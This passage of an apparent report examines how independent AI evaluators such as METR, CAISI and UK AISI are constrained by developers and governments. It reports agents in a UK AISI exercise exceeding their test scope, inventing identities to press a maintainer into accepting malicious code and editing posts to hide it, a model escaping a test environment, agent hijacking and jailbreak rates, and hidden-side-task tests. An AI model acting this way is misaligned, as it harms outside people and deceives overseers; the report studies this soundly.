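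The March review also shows that an evaluator with private access can assess material the public cannot see. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's report on sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The public version of that report lacked five passages. METR assessed each cut by its scope, Anthropic's reason for it, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether it bore on any of METR's disagreements. Four of the cuts were labelled "intellectual property", although one of those was only commercially sensitive, and the fifth was for public safety. METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought the company could have released part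 of one.

The private correspondence had more effect. METR had initially objected that the report said too little about whether Claude's training tasks rewarded the pursuit of power. Anthropic then shared the results of an automated scan of those tasks, and METR downgraded the objection from significant to minor. METR also learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that Anthropic's staff had then done a basic check of those by hand.

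In another exchange, Anthropic said that an experiment on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a hidden side task unnoticed, had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to suspect uncaught errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

Private conversations with Anthropic changed parts of METR's result. METR says this was because of the information it received, which was not always favorable to Anthropic. Readers can't confirm this because the public report doesn't include the correspondence, but METR does mark the points where private material changed its mind.

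### Drafts and an unused veto

Sharing a draft review with the company is reasonable because the company can catch factual errors, but it also gives the company time to fix whatever the reviewer has criticised. METR reviewed both the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's sabotage report and published both reviews. It did the same in May, and each time it told readers to refer to the review of the original. If METR had published only the later reviews, the public would have seen a tidier argument from Anthropic and fewer complaints from METR, without knowing how the argument had looked before an outsider read it.

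Anthropic had more power over the October review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing from Anthropic, including an improvement to their methodology, but did not change any conclusions.

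A veto is a problem for readers even if the company never uses it, because they see only the reviews it allowed and can't count any it blocked. The published reviews could be the milder ones. The content of this review is somewhat reassuring. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. A company that allows such criticism to be published has a fairly high bar for a veto. The finding about monitoring shows that the public loses information when a developer edits its own evidence, because someone who read only the public report would have thought better of the monitoring than METR did.

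The narrow scope probably mattered more here than the veto. The reviewers worked from the risk report alone and called their review relatively lightweight. They could point out that Anthropic's evidence was thin, but they couldn't collect better evidence.

### What Anthropic removed in November

The cuts to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) were more serious than the minor ones in March. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether any finding depended on the missing material. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some of the cuts were hard to describe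 without revealing the redacted information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The redactions left the headline finding unchanged but removed the evidence needed to check it. This is a bigger loss than it would be for a simple pass or fail, because much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR acknowledged that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. Two competent teams could have reached different estimates from the same material, and outsiders can see only METR's estimate.

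Even so, the public learned things that Anthropic had not chosen to emphasise. In its public report of August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the unpublished version, as Brinsa reports it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called that figure more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress,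 based on what it expected from future models. It is unclear whether METR's review prompted this.

### The case for secrecy

Anthropic described the November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The motive is commercial, but there is also a safety argument for it. If the danger under study is that AI research is getting faster, publishing how one laboratory sped up would add to the danger by helping others do the same. A wholly independent evaluator might well have made some of the same cuts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information would help malicious actors, and that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive.

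Critics of the companies concede much of this. Brundage and colleagues, who want far tougher auditing, accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential, and that an expert often has to interpret them anyway. Companies already show sensitive records to financial auditors, prospective buyers and hired hackers under controlled terms. A developer can let a few members of the audit team read the most delicate material on its premises, and the auditor can give a full report to the company's board or a regulator while the public gets a shorter one. (Three of the paper's contributors work at METR, and others work for organisations that would gain from a larger market for audits.)

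Confidentiality is harder to defend when the developer alone decides what counts as confidential. The same fact can help competitors and embarrass the company, and someone reading the redacted report can't tell which concern led the company to remove it. METR's right to say whether a redaction mattered partly addresses this problem, because METR can at least warn readers when something important is missing.

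In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works with METR, argues that outside scientists should have enough of an evaluator's evidence to form their own view. They will have to trust the evaluator not to lie, she says, but should not have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. Publishing the evidence would also let people judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. Her example is METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The report described its methods but withheld the prompts and code, and she thinks a careful reader can still interpret it about as well as she can.

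The November assessment fell well short of that standard, because readers had to trust both METR's honesty and its judgement about ambiguous material. Cotra's argument also complicates the companies' case. She finds that researchers at rival developers study one another's published reports to learn how to train and monitor models safely, and that competitors can't easily exchange such details in private. Companies may slow a race by keeping secret how to build stronger models, but if they don't share how to supervise them, each is left to make the same mistakes on its own.

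OpenAI reviewed METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 before publication, and the published version omitted, among other things, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some details of a checklist of assurances. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed the omissions publicly and wrote that none had affected the report's conclusions or tone. He considered the company's review reasonable because METR hadn't intended the report as robust formal oversight. A year later, developers were offering METR's presence on their premises as a form of oversight, which makes it much harder to justify giving them the same latitude over what METR publishes.

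### Evaluators inside the company

Kalkar and colleagues recount that in September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing outside evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the idea in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes station inside banks.

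Anthropic announced the first team on 15 October. Its six METR employees get company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto. This is a clear improvement on the terms of the October review, though Anthropic can still require some redactions.

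Evaluators learn more when they work closely with a developer. An employee hears about a worrying result before anyone has written it up, can ask the person who ran the experiment, and finds out about models that have no public name. An outsider who reviews a finished report sees only what the company chose to include. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company itself understands.

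But the arrangement depends on Anthropic's continued consent, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. This dependence is the main criticism in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), which argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, too few staff, and too little distance from AI companies. The last point draws on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw from the work altogether under the standards of financial auditing, which would generally treat having lived with or dated someone at the company as a conflict of interest.

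Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms. The absence of a veto addresses part of the complaint, but not the point about revocable access, and six people are few for a company of Anthropic's size. The social ties are harder to weigh. The field is small, and a rule excluding everyone with friends at an AI company would exclude many of the people who understand the models. METR's published criticisms are evidence that friendship hasn't silenced it, but they can't show whether friendship has softened some of its wording.

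Anthropic is also using SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, the consulting firm, as evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues describe the arrangement with Accenture as a partnership to create a full-service evaluation practice. This arrangement fits awkwardly with Anthropic's own criteria, which say that an evaluator should have no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a commercial alliance under which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude and sell services built on it. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, so it may technically meet the criteria. But it has little to gain from telling potential clients that Claude is unsafe while selling them services built on Claude. The alliance is a reason to discount a favourable report from Accenture,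 though it is not evidence that anyone has altered one.

Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of embedded evaluation, and that limits on information and time raise further doubts. They also worry that embedded work will become the normal form of evaluation, which would suit the needs of developers better than those of hospitals, employers and the public. The November assessment illustrates the tension over publication, since a company that gives up its veto but keeps a broad right to redact can still control how much of the supporting evidence readers see. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, which is in early talks to become an evaluator itself, has stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatability is the hardest of these to achieve, because a second team can't redo work that only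 six people had permission to see.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on a company's employees, who know which records exist and which questions to ask. On 9 October 2026, less than a month after the commitments on embedding, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company spoke of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

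The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals had discouraged people inside the company from disagreeing openly about safety.

The two accounts can both be partly true. Someone whose work includes talking to an evaluator can still pass on something a rule forbids, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more readily when the disclosure is inconvenient. Public statements from the two sides don't show which happened. Whichever account is right, an OpenAI employee with something awkward to tell METR now has a strong reason to ask a lawyer first, and some will probably decide to say nothing, leaving METR unaware of what it missed.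 Nobody has shown that the dismissals changed any published METR result. They are more likely to limit what later METR evaluations cover.

The case also bears on hiring. Korbak, then at UK AISI, and Balesni, then at Apollo Research, were the lead authors on *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a widely read July 2025 paper on supervising models through their written reasoning. Both had since moved to OpenAI, whose models those two bodies test. People who make such moves can bring an evaluator's standards into a company, and these two may have done so. But the evaluator loses scarce expertise, and its remaining staff see where they could find a well-paid next job. There is no sign that either man was lenient towards OpenAI before joining it, and the circumstances of their departure hardly suggest it. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless recommend cooling-off periods for moves in either direction,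 because readers of an evaluation can't know which of its authors is thinking about a job with the developer.

### The next model, and what closer access costs

Whatever the other terms of access, a developer may decline to share its next model. An evaluator that loses access to leading models soon has few current findings to report. No developer has publicly cut off METR for an unwelcome finding, and Anthropic gave METR staff desks in October after receiving a harsh review in May. This may reflect tolerance of criticism. METR may also have learned to keep its reviews within limits that developers would accept, which would leave them no reason to withdraw access. The published criticisms make the second explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

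For every evaluator of closed models, closer access yields better evidence but also gives the evaluator more to lose. As in the previous section's worked example, suppose a distant evaluator with only ordinary queries passes 95% of safe models and 40% of unsafe ones, and has a 10% chance of being captured. Starting from even odds, its pass makes a reader 67% confident that a model is safe. An evaluator inside the company has a better test, which passes only 10% of unsafe models. If working inside the company raised the chance of capture to 30%, a pass would still be more informative than the distant evaluator's, making the reader 72% confident. The two passes are equally informative when the insider's chance of capture reaches about 41%. At 50%, the insider's pass makes the reader only 64% confident.

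On these invented figures, an evaluator should accept substantial dependence in return for substantial access. The conclusion weakens if the access is shallower than it looks, for instance if the evaluator has a desk and a login but the company declines its important requests. The conclusion also assumes that readers know the terms of the arrangement. Readers largely knew them for METR's reviews, because METR had negotiated the right to disclose them, but did not know them for FrontierMath.

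Developers have so much power over the bodies that test their models because the company that grants access also bears the consequences of the report. Pooled funding or a law that requires audits, such as the one in Illinois that takes effect in 2028, would weaken that link. Until then, a developer that dislikes its evaluator can wait for their agreement to end and choose another.

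## What happens when an AI evaluator answers to one of the competing governments?

A public institute doesn't need a developer's money, and a developer can't replace it with a friendlier evaluator when an agreement runs out. But it takes instructions from politicians whose country may be competing with the country whose models it tests. The American centre CAISI is the clearest case, because the government wrote that competition into its mandate, and because journalists and a senator publicly questioned in 2026 what it was allowed to publish.

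No public evidence shows that anyone altered a CAISI test score. There is much more evidence that politicians decided whose models the centre would report on and how to present the results. According to press reports, since June 2026 they have also restricted which results the centre can publish.

### A mandate to test rivals and promote American industry

According to NIST's page on the centre, the centre's duties include assessing "U.S. and adversary SI systems" (SI stands for super intelligence and here means AI), the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. The centre is also meant to represent American interests abroad, which includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring "U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

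These tasks can conflict. Suppose the centre found that an American model gave real help to someone making a chemical weapon. The centre is supposed to evaluate such risks, but it is also supposed to resist foreign regulation it considers unnecessary, and publishing the finding would give European regulators a good argument for restricting the model. The same finding about a Chinese model would not create this conflict, so even entirely honest staff could find that report much easier to get approved.

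The centre is also the American industry's main government contact for testing. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, so it needs their goodwill as well as the administration's.

None of this breaches operational independence under Debelle and Fischer's distinction. An elected government may decide that its testers should watch a rival's models, and it has practical reasons to. American businesses use Chinese models, and the US government is unlikely to get a Chinese developer to open its records, so outside testing is one of the few ways to learn about the models. But the mandate gives Chinese readers written evidence of which way the centre might be biased.

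### The DeepSeek evaluation and the Commerce Secretary

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built by CAISI with universities and other federal agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.

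The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's refusals), the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also scored how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives.

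In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department contains NIST, said the report was clear that "American AI dominates", and that DeepSeek's weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

The test results don't support that last claim. CAISI had tested models from one Chinese company, so it had learned nothing about French or Korean models, or about those from other Chinese companies. A business could reasonably conclude that an agent built on DeepSeek needs strong protection against hijacking. But Lutnick's conclusion was about where a model comes from, and CAISI had not tested whether origin has any effect.

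The announcement also overstated a finding on price. One heading says that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but the supporting figure is for a single American model, which cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. The announcement gives no such figure for the other three American models.

These are problems of presentation. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a sceptical laboratory in Beijing could rerun the public benchmarks. But for the private benchmarks, a foreign reader has to trust a centre whose minister announced the result as a national victory.

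### The joint test of Kimi K3

CAISI's next prominent test of a Chinese model came at a tense moment. On 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, then widely considered China's strongest model, and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. American officials accused Moonshot of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Researchers replied that there was no evidence for this, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). President Trump was also under pressure to respond because many companies preferred Chinese models to more powerful but more expensive American ones, according to CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026).

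On 23 July CAISI and the British institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task gives a model a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The institutes also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

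| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (the previous best open-weight model) | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome in ExploitBench. The leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most successful models in earlier tests.

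UK AISI and CAISI disclosed the limits of their evaluation. They called the results preliminary and explained that the way Moonshot hosted the model had restricted them to a selection of tests. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability used only ExploitBench, so it was less certain than the estimates for other models. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. They also disclosed that they had tested the American models without the safeguards that the public versions have, to measure the most those models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

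The results therefore supported two readings. Kimi K3 was far behind in ability, but it might still have been the more useful model at the time for someone who wanted help with a cyber-attack, because it didn't refuse. The South China Morning Post, which published Shen's article, focused on the gap in ability and presented the result as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese open-source AI. Two weeks later Frontier Security, an American company, reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment made by UK AISI, though it hadn't attacked anyone outside. Frontier Security's chief executive said the lack of guardrails made Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model", according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

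This makes it difficult to say whether the joint test went against CAISI's interest. An official in Beijing who suspects CAISI of exaggerating the danger of Chinese models has little reason to doubt its report that Kimi K3 is mediocre at hacking. An official who suspects it of advertising American products would see the same report as more advertising. In the earlier worked example, readers could correct for the bias because they knew its direction. That is harder with a test of dangerous capability, because a high score makes a model look both more dangerous and more capable.

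Britain's participation made the figures somewhat more credible, because a second institute with its own staff had to put its name to them and would have been embarrassed if they proved wrong. But Britain is an American ally and its institute relies on American developers for access, so a suspicious Chinese reader would not consider the two institutes independent of each other.

### What CAISI could publish after June 2026

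By the time of the Kimi K3 test, CAISI had already lost some of its freedom to publish. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI security. It directed the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" (quoted in a letter from the Office of Senator Budd, 2026) for the cyber abilities of advanced models. They would also decide when a model was capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

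A week later, the Wall Street Journal cited several people familiar with the matter as saying that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do (recounted in Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The White House has not published any such instruction, so its wording and any exceptions are unknown.

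Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help later researchers and the whole field of AI testing. Even his defence of open publication rested partly on competition with China. He praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones, and for revealing flaws in DeepSeek's models so that businesses could avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". He supported the NSA's involvement and did not ask for CAISI to be independent of the administration.

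CAISI continued to publish. NIST's list of the centre's announcements includes three assessments of models released after the reported instruction or shortly before it publicly took effect: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all Chinese. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, both from Z.ai. The later entries are only general guidance on preparing for incidents during testing and on measuring how much AI helps people with harmful tasks. CAISI's September 2025 report named the American models used for comparison, but its Kimi K3 results, as Shen noted, left the leading American models anonymous.

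The pattern is consistent with an instruction to keep quiet about American models, but doesn't prove there was one. It may also have begun before June, since the last listed test that focused mainly on an American model seems to be a joint one with the British, from when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute.

Publishing about only one side can mislead readers even if every report is accurate. Suppose an honest centre tests ten American and ten Chinese models and finds serious weaknesses in four of each. If it publishes only the Chinese results, the public reads four well-founded warnings about Chinese models and none about American ones. Repeating the published tests would confirm the results but wouldn't correct the false impression that the Chinese models are worse. Readers also couldn't infer anything from the centre's silence about a particular American model, because it would be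 silent whatever it had found.

There are legitimate reasons to treat the two groups differently. A detailed account of how an unreleased American model breaks into networks could help a foreign intelligence service, and the developer probably shared the model in confidence. Anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model, so network defenders need to know quickly what it can do. These reasons justify withholding dangerous details, but not every conclusion about American models. The British institute was able to publish a critical report on two of them that same summer.

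### Closer to the White House

CAISI's leadership was also unstable. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, a new director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

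Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the director of science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Budd wrote to both men. On 12 October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a White House official's statement that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move.

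The Associated Press reported on 8 November that, according to two former government officials, the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration would politicise decisions on matters such as bioweapons, and might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. The Associated Press also wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That claim is too broad, because the centre has published guidance as well as reports on Chinese models.

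Others told the Associated Press that the new arrangement might bring the centre more attention and money. They have a point, because evaluations protect people only if decision makers read them. But the same officials would receive the centre's findings, supervise its staff and be politically accountable for American leadership in AI. These are the officials who most want good news about American companies, and they could discourage an unwelcome finding with a remark in a meeting, leaving no document for an outsider to find.

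### The British report on American models

UK AISI also answers to a government, one closely allied with Washington. Yet on 4 August 2026 the institute published a damaging account of two American models and of its own mistakes. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks over 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

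The institute counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models did not go out of bounds in any of their combined 44 runs.

In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

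The institute's set-up contributed to the incident. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. Nobody was watching the runs live. General security monitoring eventually detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute admitted that it hadn't reconsidered the risks of internet access quickly enough as models improved, and said it planned to have METR review the incident.

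AISI nevertheless described the episode as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". That description was generous, because the episode was an accident that its testers had not been looking for. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that AISI declined interviews about it and that the British government did not make its staff available. The researchers he interviewed disagreed about how much the models were to blame. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research took the behaviour extremely seriously, because it had appeared in models from several developers that all had strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

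The companies mostly objected to the test conditions. In comments to the BBC, Anthropic said the set-up did not represent any model it deploys, and OpenAI said the conditions did not reflect ordinary use. In a statement in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a broader conversation about testing capable agents safely and said it looked forward to working with the institute on the incident. Neither company's replies contradicted the institute's account of what the agents did. By the end of the month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) referred to "a series of unauthorized actions" by Mythos 5.

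Five weeks after the report, Anthropic reportedly left UK AISI out of pre-release testing of a new model, Mythos 5.1. This was the first such exclusion for an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The timing raises the suspicion of a reprisal, but the institute may also have been unable to run the most important tests for such a model in early September. It had paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and resumed most of them only around the start of October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026).

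### How Xinhua presented the British findings

The British report was useful to China, which could cite a Western government's criticism of American AI. The Chinese state news agency, Xinhua, covered it under the headline *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为* (roughly, "Some US AI models found to persist in harmful behaviour during tests") (张, 2026). The Chinese business outlet Yicai named Anthropic and OpenAI in its headline, *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控*, but left out their nationality (吕, 2026).

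The text below Xinhua's headline was fairly careful. It gave the right numbers and explained that the testers had opened up internet access and turned off some safeguards. It also said that the public versions of the models differ, that there was no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing, and that nobody was harmed. It included both companies' replies. It didn't mention the faulty prompts, although doing so would have made the models look a little better. Overall, Xinhua stayed closer to the evidence than Lutnick had with the DeepSeek results.

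The headline still suggests a national comparison that the exercise can't support. UK AISI did not name the other five models in its announcement, so readers can't tell whether any were Chinese or whether Chinese models would have behaved better under the same conditions. An independent evaluator can't prevent its results from being used this way, but it can publish enough detail for readers to see where the headline goes further than the test, as UK AISI did here.

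### China's association

China has no close equivalent of CAISI. Its AI Safety and Development Association represents the country in international discussions of AI safety more than it tests models, so it has few results that a government could distort. Foreign readers also have no body of published Chinese tests from which to judge whether the association would criticise a Chinese developer.

The difference also affects what each country can learn about the other's models. Americans can download the leading Chinese models and test them at leisure, but Chinese researchers can't do the same with closed American models, whose developers don't offer them in China. Even an association with a large laboratory and complete freedom could more easily examine its own country's models than its rival's. That helps explain why Xinhua turned to a British report for evidence about Mythos 5.

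### Measurement, and the decisions around it

A government could distort the measurements themselves by changing scores, giving one country's models fewer attempts, or dropping tasks on which a rival country's models did well. There is no public evidence that CAISI or UK AISI has done any of this. The institutes themselves disclosed the setting most likely to arouse suspicion in the Kimi K3 test, the disabled American safeguards, and ExploitBench is open, so anyone can check the score. The known measurement errors, such as the faulty British prompts, look like ordinary mistakes.

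Politics clearly influences what CAISI evaluates, because that influence is written into its mandate and into the presidential action plan's instruction to evaluate Chinese models. Lutnick's statement is equally clear evidence of political influence on how the evaluations are framed. The evidence of influence on publication is weaker. It consists of a newspaper report based on unnamed sources, a senator's letter responding to that report, and a publication list consistent with it.

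This ordering partly reflects what outsiders can see. A minister's statement is public, while a changed score would leave a trace only inside the institute. The lack of evidence of tampering is most reassuring for open-weight models and public benchmarks, where someone could have caught a false score. It is much less reassuring for classified tests of closed models, the kind the June order moved to the security agencies. Outsiders could not detect tampering in those tests, and insiders who did would risk prosecution if they revealed classified results.

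A foreign government should not dismiss CAISI's 94% figure for DeepSeek's jailbreaks just because Lutnick boasted about the report. The published numbers are probably honest, but the missing reports may be about American models.

### Why use a state evaluator at all?

Governments know things about threats that private testers don't. An intelligence agency may know which techniques a hostile state's hackers use, or how close a terrorist group has come to making a pathogen, and can build tests around that knowledge. An evaluator without access to such secrets may spend its time on dangers that real attackers don't care about. CAISI built some of its benchmarks with other federal agencies, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped UK AISI make its tests safer. Budd called the NSA's expertise world-class and wanted the agency to work with CAISI.

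The drawback is that the fewest people see the results of the best-informed tests. A classified result can guide the American government and perhaps the developer, but it can't reassure a foreign government. This may be acceptable to a country that only wants to protect its own networks.

States can also compel developers to cooperate, which private evaluators cannot. The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. A legislature could give an AI institute similar powers, but neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has done so. In September 2026 Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them. Until a law grants the power to compel, a state evaluator lacks that advantage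 of belonging to a government but still has all the drawbacks.

The strongest argument for a public institute is probably that citizens can hold it to account. Budd could write to the officials responsible for CAISI, and in August Congress began asking why the institute's reports had stopped. Outsiders could also use freedom-of-information law, as one group did. A private evaluator has no duty to answer a senator, and voters can't remove its directors.

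That attempt shows how far accountability depends on the government's cooperation. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework that gives the centre a role in testing leading models before release. It still hadn't published the framework by 10 September, CBS News reported. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without them, neither an American voter nor a Chinese official can check whether the centre follows its own government's rules when it tests an American model.

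## What do weapons inspectors and the Huawei testing centre show about pressure from states?

AI safety institutes are young, and governments hold most of the documents that would show whether politicians interfered with them. Older inspection bodies have left more evidence, including organisational plans, yearly audits and a tribunal ruling. This section examines three of them: the UN commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s, the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, and a British centre that tested equipment from the Chinese company Huawei.

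The public evidence does not show that a government changed a technical finding in any of these cases. The American government reportedly used the Iraq commission as cover for spying, led the campaign to remove the head of the chemical weapons organisation, and disrupted the Huawei centre with trade sanctions. These actions mostly harmed the inspectors' standing, leadership and working conditions.

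### American technicians in UNSCOM

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify that Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM relied mainly on staff lent and paid by national governments, according to the United Nations (2000) organisational plan for UNSCOM's successor. This caused trouble as early as 1991, when American team leaders on one inspection reported their findings directly to Washington until Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNSCOM, stopped them.

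Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N*, described a much larger breach. UNSCOM watched more than 300 Iraqi sites with video cameras, and inspectors at first drove out from Baghdad to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad through a chain of radio relays. The American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the relays that could pick up microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders and their troops, and placed some of the relays near important military links.

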